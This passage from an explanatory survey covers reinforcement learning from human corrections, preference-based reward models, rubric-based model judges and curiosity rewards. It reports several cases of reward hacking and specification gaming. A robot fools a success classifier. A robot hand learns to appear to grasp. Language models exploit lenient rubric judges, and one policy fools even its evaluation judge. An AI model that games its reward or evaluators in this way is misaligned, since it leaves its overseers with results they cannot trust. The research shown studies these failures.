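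In TAMER, a positive signal from the trainer can lower the prediction for an action if the signal is smaller than predicted. In a made-up example, TAMER predicts a signal of 3 for staying, because the trainer had earlier pressed the button many times in quick succession, and 2 for driving forward. The agent stays, and the trainer presses once, which counts as 1. TAMER treats 1 as the correct value for staying, so with a learning rate of 0.6 its prediction changes by 0.6 × (1 − 3) = −1.2, to 1.8. Driving forward now has the higher prediction.

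In COACH, the same press means that staying was better than usual. If the robot stays with probability 0.7 and the learning rate is 0.1, its preference for staying rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03, and its preference for driving forward falls by 0.03. TAMER's update would be right if people scored actions on a fixed scale, since weaker praise would then mean that the action was worse than the robot had estimated.

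MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that built on earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to exploit COACH's features, so the test doesn't show how well an ordinary user would do. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges when the feedback equals the advantage exactly, but the advantage depends on the agent's policy, which a trainer can only estimate by watching the agent.

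Delayed feedback also causes errors. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and this robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a signal could arrive 6 to 24 actions late. COACH assigned each signal to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before that. The right delay varies by trainer and task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), a delay of just over one second worked.

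### Asking people whether the robot has succeeded

People can judge whether the task is done instead of judging individual actions. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, Singh (2019) describes a robot that learned from about 80 pictures of successful outcomes. A classifier trained on the pictures estimated the probability of success, and the robot received this estimate as its reward.

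A fixed classifier is easy to fool. In one test, a robot had to push an object onto a red marker. It found an odd arm position, absent from the classifier's training data, that the classifier rated as certain success even though the object was still in the wrong place. Singh's team therefore kept training the classifier, labelling the states the robot had most recently reached as failures and the user's pictures as successes. The robot also showed the user some of its own images and asked whether each was a success.

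Pushing a mug onto a coaster took slightly over an hour of robot time and 25 such questions. Putting a book into a free slot on a shelf and draping a cloth over a box each took under four hours and fewer than 75 questions. In the cloth task, a robot trained instead with a hand-written reward for moving the gripper closer to its final position moved in a straight line to the goal and failed to drape the cloth. But that robot also had no camera images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

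### Taking over the controls

HIL-SERL combines a success classifier with human takeovers. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained it on tasks such as assembling a computer, a shelf and part of a car dashboard (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

An operator first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect images for the classifier, usually 200 of success and 1,000 of failure. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to fail. The interventions are frequent at first and become shorter and rarer as the robot improves.

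Whereas HG-DAgger simply copies the operator, HIL-SERL uses the reward to estimate the value of every action, so it can learn to do better than a clumsy correction. Because later rewards are discounted, it also learns to work faster. It stores the corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and draws half of each training batch from each store.

The table shows five of the 12 individual skills tested. The baseline is HG-DAgger, which used the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

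| Task | Training time (hours) | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB connector | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of all 12 skills, while imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. It was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. For two skills, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, corrections during training were impractical or undesirable, so HIL-SERL was compared with a policy that only copied demonstrations.

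With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on the object-flipping task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, success was 0% on all three. Corrections therefore seem to help most in precise tasks where the robot must keep reacting to contact.

The comparison with HG-DAgger shows that reinforcement learning can learn more from the same corrections, though HIL-SERL also used the 1,200 labelled images to train its classifier. Luo and colleagues trained each skill from scratch, varied the conditions only modestly and did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings.

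### Combining corrections with practice

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies a similar idea to longer tasks. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started from a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes in tests with time limits of between 200 seconds and ten minutes.

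A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, where it is 0 for a success and a large negative number for a failure. A second network learns to predict the return, which is the sum of the remaining rewards. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left. If the network predicts −60 now and −45 ten steps later, the advantage of those ten steps is −10 − 45 + 60 = 5, because the robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten. If it instead predicts −58 after ten steps of fumbling, the advantage is −8.

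RECAP labels each action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, except that human corrections are always labeled "positive". It trains the model to predict actions with this label as an extra input. Operators then run the model with the label set to "positive", so it can learn from bad attempts without copying them.

For box assembly, the team collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds. If every attempt had lasted the ten minutes allowed in the tests, an operator would have watched 60 hours of takeover attempts per round. Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task, RECAP doubled successful boxes per hour, and the final robots folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the time limit. RECAP also more than doubled hourly output for espresso and varied laundry and roughly halved their failure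 rates. Success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team measured on button-up shirts.

The results provide more evidence about practice than about corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised hourly output by 50%. None of the main experiments repeated box assembly without corrections, so how much they contributed to that task is unknown. Amin and colleagues describe corrections as useful for fixing large mistakes and finding new solutions, but not for improving subtler qualities such as speed.

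### Reducing the need for a person

Several projects from 2026 use HIL-SERL as a baseline and try to learn more from each correction or need fewer corrections. *UniIntervene* (2026) adds a learned recovery policy that can take over from the operator. On five manipulation tasks with a real arm, it raised average success by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL. The drop in interventions is the more reliable result, because each task had only 20 test episodes, so one episode changes a task's success rate by five percentage points.

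Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), averaged 89.67% over five real tasks, the highest of the methods compared under matched training budgets, after 29 to 131 minutes of effective training per task. HIL-SERL's original result was higher, at 100%, but on different tasks. The automatic helper handles routine interventions, so the robot may still receive a lot of help in total. On some tasks the helper alone produced no further successes to learn from, and a person had to step in.

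### What supervisors cost and what they miss

Counting interventions understates the human effort, because someone has to watch to know when to intervene. In the robot experiments of *Q-OIL* (2026), which follow HIL-SERL's set-up, a supervisor monitors training and also rearranges the objects by hand before every episode. RECAP also relies on people for labels, corrections and resets.

Corrections vary in quality, especially on complicated robots. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people who take over a humanoid robot often move it hesitantly, inefficiently or wrongly, and that methods that treat them as experts can learn these faults. RECAP runs this risk because it labels every correction as positive. ROVE instead trains a value function on mixed-quality experience and uses it to decide what to learn from.

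A late correction can also mislead the learner in another way. Suppose a robot tilts a full cup and the operator always rescues it just in time. A policy that copies the operator learns to rescue a tilted cup but gets no example of keeping it level. A method that estimates values may assign a high value to tilting, since the attempt usually ends in success. Luo and colleagues saw a related problem. They advise operators against repeatedly making long interventions that complete the task, because this inflates the value estimates and can make training unstable.

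People also can't correct faults that they don't notice or don't count as faults. In one of RECAP's laundry tests, the model trained on demonstrations often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The team made an upward-facing collar a condition of success and ran two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, after which the robot succeeded 97% of the time. If the raters had ignored the collar, the success labels would have given the robot no signal to change how it folded.

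Most of these systems still depend on a sparse success label, but people decide what counts as success at different stages. HIL-SERL's operators do so before the main training, when they collect images for the classifier. In Singh's system, people label new cases at the robot's request during training, while RECAP's raters judge each attempt afterwards. RECAP's raters assess several aspects of quality, but the reward combines them into one success label, which doesn't indicate whether the collar or the sleeve was wrong.

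A single success label works reasonably well for inserting a memory card, which is either in its slot or not. For a task such as tidying a flat, people may disagree about what counts as success, and may find it easier to say which of two attempts they prefer.

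## Learning the reward from preferences and rubrics

Designers can collect many judgements about which of two attempts is better and fit a reward function to them, instead of writing one by hand. This function, called a reward model, is usually a neural network that takes an output or a stretch of behaviour and returns a number. The agent then trains on that number as it would on a hand-written reward.

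### Turning choices into numbers

The usual way to fit the numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians introduced in 1952. It assumes that every option has a reward, and that people choose the option with the higher reward more often, but not always:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, people should prefer A with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A reward fitted this way can therefore rank two briefings without indicating whether either is good enough to send.

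The fitting is itself error-driven. Suppose the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A, and the person chooses B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the reward of A falls by 0.073 and the reward of B rises by 0.073. If the person had chosen A, as the model expected, the rewards would have moved apart by only 0.027 each. (In a neural network, the same error changes the weights that produce the rewards.)

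The Bradley–Terry model treats every inconsistency as noise. If 73% of people firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B, the fitted difference in reward is 1, the same as for one person who wavers and picks A 73% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce the choices of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Comparing, fitting and optimising

The modern form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run side by side:

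1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or skips the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. It predicts a reward for each step, and the sum over a clip goes into the Bradley–Terry formula.

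Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes choose wrongly even when the answer is obvious. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, it beat an agent trained with the same kind of algorithm on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. A simulated hopping robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward function, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

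Each comparison took contractors three to five seconds and carried very little information. The method works because the reward model generalises from these judgements to behaviour nobody has judged. People therefore had to assess less than 1% of what the agent did, whereas a trainer using COACH has to keep watching the agent.

This generalisation can also go wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this, because people could see the new behaviour and rank it lower.

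### Quality rises, then falls

Measuring how far a learned reward can be trusted takes many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

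The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. This is over-optimisation, where raising the learned reward past some point lowers real quality.

One way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by KL divergence, which expresses how far the resulting distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

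R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as made-up values. Quality then peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, with a score of 1.25. Choosing from 60,000 answers lowers it to about 1.16. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened at 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, R = d(α − β ln d).

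Noise alone can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the learned reward is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting answers that score one point higher then raises true quality by half a point on average, so quality still goes up. For it to fall, the relationship between learned reward and true quality has to change as the answers become more extreme. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are far too long.

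Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A penalty on divergence from the original model acted much like stopping training early, and did not improve the best trade-off between divergence and quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

The gold standard in Gao and colleagues' experiment was also a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They give an example of this gap, a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have corrected it.

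Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train a policy directly on the preferred and rejected answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their over-optimisation follows the same kind of curve as it does with a separate reward model. Correcting the objective for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

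More recent work has looked at how much pressure a given amount of data can support. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Beyond a certain divergence, the data no longer contain enough information to pick out better answers. If the improvement is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

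Their experiments covered that range, with a model of 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. The square-root-log curve fitted the results far better than a straight line or a plain square root. For the smallest reward models, it explained 99.2% of the variation, barely more than the 99.0% explained by an ordinary logarithm. Either curve implies steeply diminishing returns. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and left training a policy and testing with human preferences to future work.

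### A small average error can hide a bad policy

Designers usually check a reward model by measuring its error on comparisons or outputs it did not train on. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that this check can be misleading. A low enough expected error guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model meets that level and still produces a bad policy.

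A reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy, because the error is averaged over the data while the policy is trained to maximise predicted reward. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is exactly right except on one kind of answer, which appears once in 10,000 samples. The model gives these answers a reward of 2, although they are worth 0. The average error is 0.0002, but the policy that maximises the learned reward produces only these worthless answers.

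Keeping the policy close to the original model limits the damage but may not prevent it. In this example, moving all the probability onto the bad answers takes a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, and a divergence of 3.9 is enough to make half the answers bad. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist under the kind of regularisation developers use with language models. The endless rallies in Pong had the same cause, since the agent moved into situations that the early comparisons hardly covered.

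A reward model that ranks every answer correctly still gives the policy little to learn from if the scores are nearly equal. In experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the spread of rewards across the initial policy's answers strongly predicted how much training improved the policy, while accuracy alone sometimes did not.

### Rubrics

A learned reward produces scores without explanations. A rubric breaks the judgement into separate requirements that people can read and change. A model judge, which is a language model with grading instructions, then checks an output against each requirement.

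Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions in medicine and science. For every question, a stronger language model wrote between 7 and 20 requirements, working from a reference answer. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The reward is the weighted share of requirements that the answer meets:

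reward = sum of the weights of the requirements met / sum of all the weights

The weights were 1.0 for essential requirements, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Say a question about chest pain has one requirement of each kind:

- essential: tell the user to seek emergency care
- important: mention the likely causes
- optional: use plain language
- pitfall: avoid recommending a dose of medicine

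An answer that meets everything except the essential requirement scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. An answer that sends the user to hospital and avoids the pitfall but omits the other two items gets the same score, though most people would consider it much better. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle, and got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing weights, but makes the score harder to explain.

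The main comparison of rubric writers used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Training on the physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, and training on rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers gave 35.9%. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was only 32.0%. Training with a judge that used no rubric but compared each answer with a reference gave nearly the same score, 31.7%, while a judge with neither a rubric nor a reference gave 23.9%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer. A generic list of criteria, such as "the response is concise", also did worse than rubrics written for each question.

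GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so some of the improvement could reflect answers that appeal to this judge. Later work gives reason to take that possibility seriously.

Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

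### How model judges go wrong

Model judges often agree with people on individual requirements. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge matched human annotators on 89.3% of 664 items, although the annotators were two of the paper's authors. Judges' accuracy varies widely on harder material. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on judges' errors, reports that 18 judges were between 56% and 85% accurate on the harder half of a set of disputed items, where guessing would give 50%.

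Model judges also tend to err on the lenient side. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) found that they marked between 55.6% and 62.9% of items as met on a benchmark where human graders marked 47.1%. Leniency matters more in training than in an exam because rewarding a wrongly accepted answer makes similar answers more common, whereas a wrongly rejected answer only loses some reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this during training. They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they counted the requirements that the training judge newly credited but three frontier models all rejected.

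With the weak judge, the share of undeserved new credits rose over training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The medical model's HealthBench score kept rising under the stronger judge, but under the weak one it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The three frontier models can also be wrong, but the count is conservative because a credit counted as undeserved only if all three rejected it.

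The mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, such as naming a drug but not its dose. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, so the stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them.

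A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even after training with the stronger judge, frontier models that saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those that saw only the question and the answers preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, and the answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation, but it is what one would expect if extra claims can earn credit and false ones aren't penalized.

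Agents may also become harder to judge as they improve. *Autorubric* (2026) measured agreement between two strong judges on reports from three research systems, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means full agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the best one. For the best system, it was only 0.31 on the most important requirements.

Several simple repairs have limited effects:

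- Asking about each requirement separately made little difference on one dataset in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Judges were right on 76% to 79% of its items this way, and grading the whole rubric at once changed this by about two points at most.
- Clarifying the wording made judges agree more with one another but not with people, according to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026).
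- Dropping items on which judges disagree raised agreement with people from 0.60 to 0.74 in *CalibratedRubric*, but left some requirements ungraded.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a stock phrase aimed at one item pays off only some of the time. All the answers to a prompt face the same items, which keeps the comparison between them fair. It can't help with a fault that no item covers.

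Policies can also learn to fool judges that reason before grading. *Checking the Checkers* describes a creative-writing experiment in which a policy trained with such judges also fooled the separate judge used to measure true quality, and won 89.6% of its comparisons on a public benchmark. However, checklist judges have trained better policies than specialised reward models that were more accurate in tests. The best way to evaluate a reward is therefore to have a judge that took no part in training grade the policy it produces.

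### A rubric that locates the fault

A rubric judge identifies which requirements failed, but most methods add up the results and pass only one number to the policy. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the judge's diagnosis to decide which parts of the output to change. The task is to write a small interactive web application from a request, such as a timed quiz on naming poker hands. Such an application can look finished even when some of its buttons do nothing.

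People set the general rules for the rubrics, including the penalty for each kind of fault. A language model applies the rules to each request. It settles ambiguous points by expanding the request, splits the result into requirements that can be checked separately, and removes any that the expanded request doesn't support. The agent also receives the expanded request, which reduces the risk of scoring it on requirements it never saw. The poker quiz has 17 requirements.

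Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the code of each application and reports its faults. The reward has stages:

- 0 if there is no usable page or the code has serious errors
- 0.1 if the code is valid but the judge concludes that it won't run properly
- R = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − penalty) if it runs

The penalty is the sum of these deductions, with at most one for each requirement:

| Type of requirement | Missing | Faulty | Minor flaw |
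|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visible effect | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In a worked example, a quiz program counts only correct answers when it calculates the player's accuracy, so the display jumps to 100% after the first correct answer. The penalty for this faulty calculation is 0.12, so the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.904. The penalties for three missing core features would add up to 1.05, but the method caps the total just below 1, so a program missing all three would still score slightly more than 0.2 and rank above one that doesn't run.

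The judge also quotes the code responsible for each fault, and a program finds related code, such as the function that displays the accuracy. Training uses GRPO with eight attempts per request. If an attempt scores below the group average, its advantage is multiplied by 3 for tokens in the quoted code and by 1.5 for tokens in the related code. An advantage of −0.5 becomes −1.5 for quoted code and −0.75 for related code, and stays at −0.5 for all other tokens.

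If the attempt did better than average, the blamed code and any code related to it keep the ordinary weight, and all other code gets 1.2 times that weight. Training still makes faulty code in a good attempt more likely, though less so than unrelated code.

Jin and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from examples, and trained several versions. The table shows the average percentage of tasks passed on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive web applications:

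| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward and diagnoses | 41.25% |
| Graded reward, with blamed code always penalised | 37.00% |

The all-or-nothing reward gave a score of 1 only if an application met every requirement, and training with it achieved almost nothing. If an application has 17 requirements and the model meets each one independently 80% of the time, only about 2% of attempts would be perfect. In about 83% of groups, all eight attempts would score 0 and provide no training signal for GRPO. A graded reward can still score a nearly complete quiz higher than a broken page.

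Always penalising blamed code worked less well than considering the whole attempt. Jin and colleagues point out that an attempt can contain a fault and still be the best in its group. For example, the deduction is 0.12 for a faulty accuracy counter and 0.25 for a missing one, so a policy that learns to avoid the faulty code by leaving out the counter gets worse.

Part of the 8.25-point gain from the diagnoses may come from larger updates rather than from finding the right code. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that tripling the weight on some tokens also makes the total update larger. They report no comparison that applies equally large weights to randomly chosen code, which would separate the two effects. They also list only one random seed for training, so some of the difference between versions could be chance.

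Pass rates rose in five of the six application categories (in humanities, from 25.53% to 54.29%) but fell from 31.58% to 24.14% in the tools category. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

Three of the ten authors also worked on MiniAppBench, and the team designed its training requests around the abilities that the target tasks require. MiniAppBench is therefore a better test of whether the method teaches the intended abilities than of whether it works elsewhere. On ArtifactsBench, which has different tasks and shares no authors with the paper, the score rose from 71.71 to 76.19. Scores also rose slightly on five tests of other abilities, such as code editing and long-document reasoning.

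The training judge infers from the source code whether a click would open a panel or a timer would end the round. It never opens the applications in a browser, so it can miss faults that appear only when the program runs. The benchmark scores come from separate evaluation procedures, so the agent is unlikely to have merely learned to write code that looks right to the judge. Running each application during training would provide more direct evidence of its behaviour.

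## Prediction error and self-set goals in place of an external reward

Reward models and rubrics still depend on somebody's judgement of what is good. An agent can also train without a task reward by computing a reward from its own errors. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, and call a reward from outside the agent extrinsic.

### Curiosity as a reward

The best-known intrinsic reward is curiosity, which pays the agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave their agent a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. A second network predicts the features of the next image from the current features and the agent's action. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

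reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The positive number η sets the scale of the reward. Suppose η = 1, the prediction is (0.2, 0.7) and the actual features are (0.5, 0.3). The squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the reward is half of that, 0.125. The predictor learns from the same error, and if it predicts (0.4, 0.4) next time, the reward falls to 0.01. The agent then gets more reward by going somewhere less familiar.

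The agent's behavior depends heavily on which features it predicts. If it had to predict every pixel, it could watch leaves moving in the wind forever, because it would never learn where each leaf goes next. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the feature network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Leaves don't help identify the action, so this training doesn't push the network to represent them.

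"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested a curious agent in a 3D maze with 40% of its view replaced by random noise. The agent, which was rewarded for its errors in predicting learned features of what it saw, still learned to reach the goal every time. A version that predicted pixels instead did much worse.

In the video game Super Mario Bros., an agent whose only reward was curiosity, measured by its prediction error, got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it in parts of the level it already knew. It never got past a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent never saw the other side, so it got no reward from prediction errors there.

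A curiosity reward can also run out. When Pathak and colleagues moved an agent from the first level to the third, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 98 after more training on curiosity alone. The agent had got stuck at a hard point with only familiar ground behind it, so its reward fell almost to zero and its policy deteriorated.

### Curiosity in 54 environments

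In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with curiosity as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal the game's real objective. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for it to get a high score.

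The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and in 70% when their features came from a network that kept its random initial weights. In Breakout, curiosity happened to reward good play, because each broken brick makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. In a larger training run on Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels.

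Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that many of the successes come from game designers leading players from one new thing to the next. The BASALT organisers chose Minecraft to avoid this kind of steering.

Curiosity can lead agents to behave in ways that don't serve the usual aim of a game. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, the rallies grew longer and longer until they broke the game emulator. Long rallies take skill, but a player who wants to win tries to end them.

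*BYOL-Explore* (2022), a later method that also uses prediction error as its reward, outperformed Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest.

### The noisy television

Curiosity assumes that errors shrink with experience, but some errors never do. Suppose a television has ten channels and a button that picks one at random. The features are ten numbers, with 1 for the channel that is showing and 0 for the rest. The best possible prediction is 0.1 for every channel, which gives a squared error of

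0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9

each time the agent presses the button. Compare this with a new room that produces an error of 5 on the first visit and half as much on each later visit. All the visits together are worth 10, however often the agent returns. The television is worth more than that after 12 presses, and continues to pay 0.9 per press.

Burda and colleagues tested this problem in a maze with nine rooms. Without the television, an agent rewarded only for reaching the far room never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television whose channel the agent could change slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

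Pathak and colleagues' features had coped with random noise that the agent couldn't affect. Here the agent's action changes the channel, so features that help identify the action will probably include the screen.

A perfectly regular process has the same effect as a random one if the predictor is too weak to learn it or has no access to what drives it.

### Rewarding the decrease in error

The usual remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward learning progress, meaning the decrease in prediction error over time. The television's error stays at 0.9 however much the agent practices, so the agent gets no reward from it. In the new room, the agent gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 for the first improvement, then 1.25, and so on. It gets no reward for situations that it already predicts perfectly or can't learn to predict.

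In 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues built an agent that sought out situations where it expected its squared prediction error to fall (Gershman, 2025, *Subjective functions*).

Progress is much harder to measure than error, because the agent has to compare its errors in similar situations at different times. Suppose individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the true improvement is 0.1. The agent needs about 800 observations before practising and 800 afterwards for that improvement to be twice the standard error of the comparison. By then the reward is for something it did long ago. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they changed the features instead.

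Someone also has to decide which situations count as similar. If the agent averages over the whole maze, progress in one room will look like progress everywhere, including at the television. If it treats every image as a separate situation, it may never see the same one twice. Rewarding progress also gives the agent no reason to persist with a skill that shows no improvement until after a lot of practice.

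### Agents that set their own goals

A curious agent seeks out surprises but has no particular goal. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) discuss agents that choose their own goals, try to reach them and reward themselves for succeeding. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

The argument against a fixed reward function is that an agent trained on one should converge on the best behaviour for it and then stop changing. If the set of tasks is bounded, training on many of them only postpones this. An endless series of tasks would need an endless supply of reward functions. In practice, researchers define a bounded space of reward functions and draw tasks from it, but it is hard to imagine a space that would cover everything people do.

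The argument is stronger about the kinds of task an agent can learn than about the number of tasks. If a goal is any arrangement of ten distinct blocks, each on one of 100 squares with stacking allowed, there are 100¹⁰ goals, far more than any agent could practise. But they are all arrangements of blocks, so an agent that mastered them all would still not have learned a different kind of task, such as pouring tea. A later section covers training across a large designed space of games.

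Most autotelic agents are also limited to choosing goals from one or more goal spaces that their designers give them. IMAGINE is a partial exception. It learns goals from a simulated tutor's descriptions and recombines the words to invent new goals. After hearing "lift the red cup" and "push the blue ball", for example, it could try to push the red cup. It still cannot invent a goal that its language has no words for.

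### Reward functions that grow harder

Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, avoid a list of goals by making the reward function itself a neural network and retraining it whenever the agent has learned to satisfy it. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy runs until, ideally, it reaches states that the network rewards. The system stores the states it visits as negative examples.
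2. The agent then acts at random for a fixed number of steps, and the system stores the states it reaches as positive examples.
3. The reward network trains to give a high value to the positive examples and a low value to the negative ones, including those from all earlier rounds.
4. A new policy learns to maximise the new reward, starting from what the previous policy had learned.

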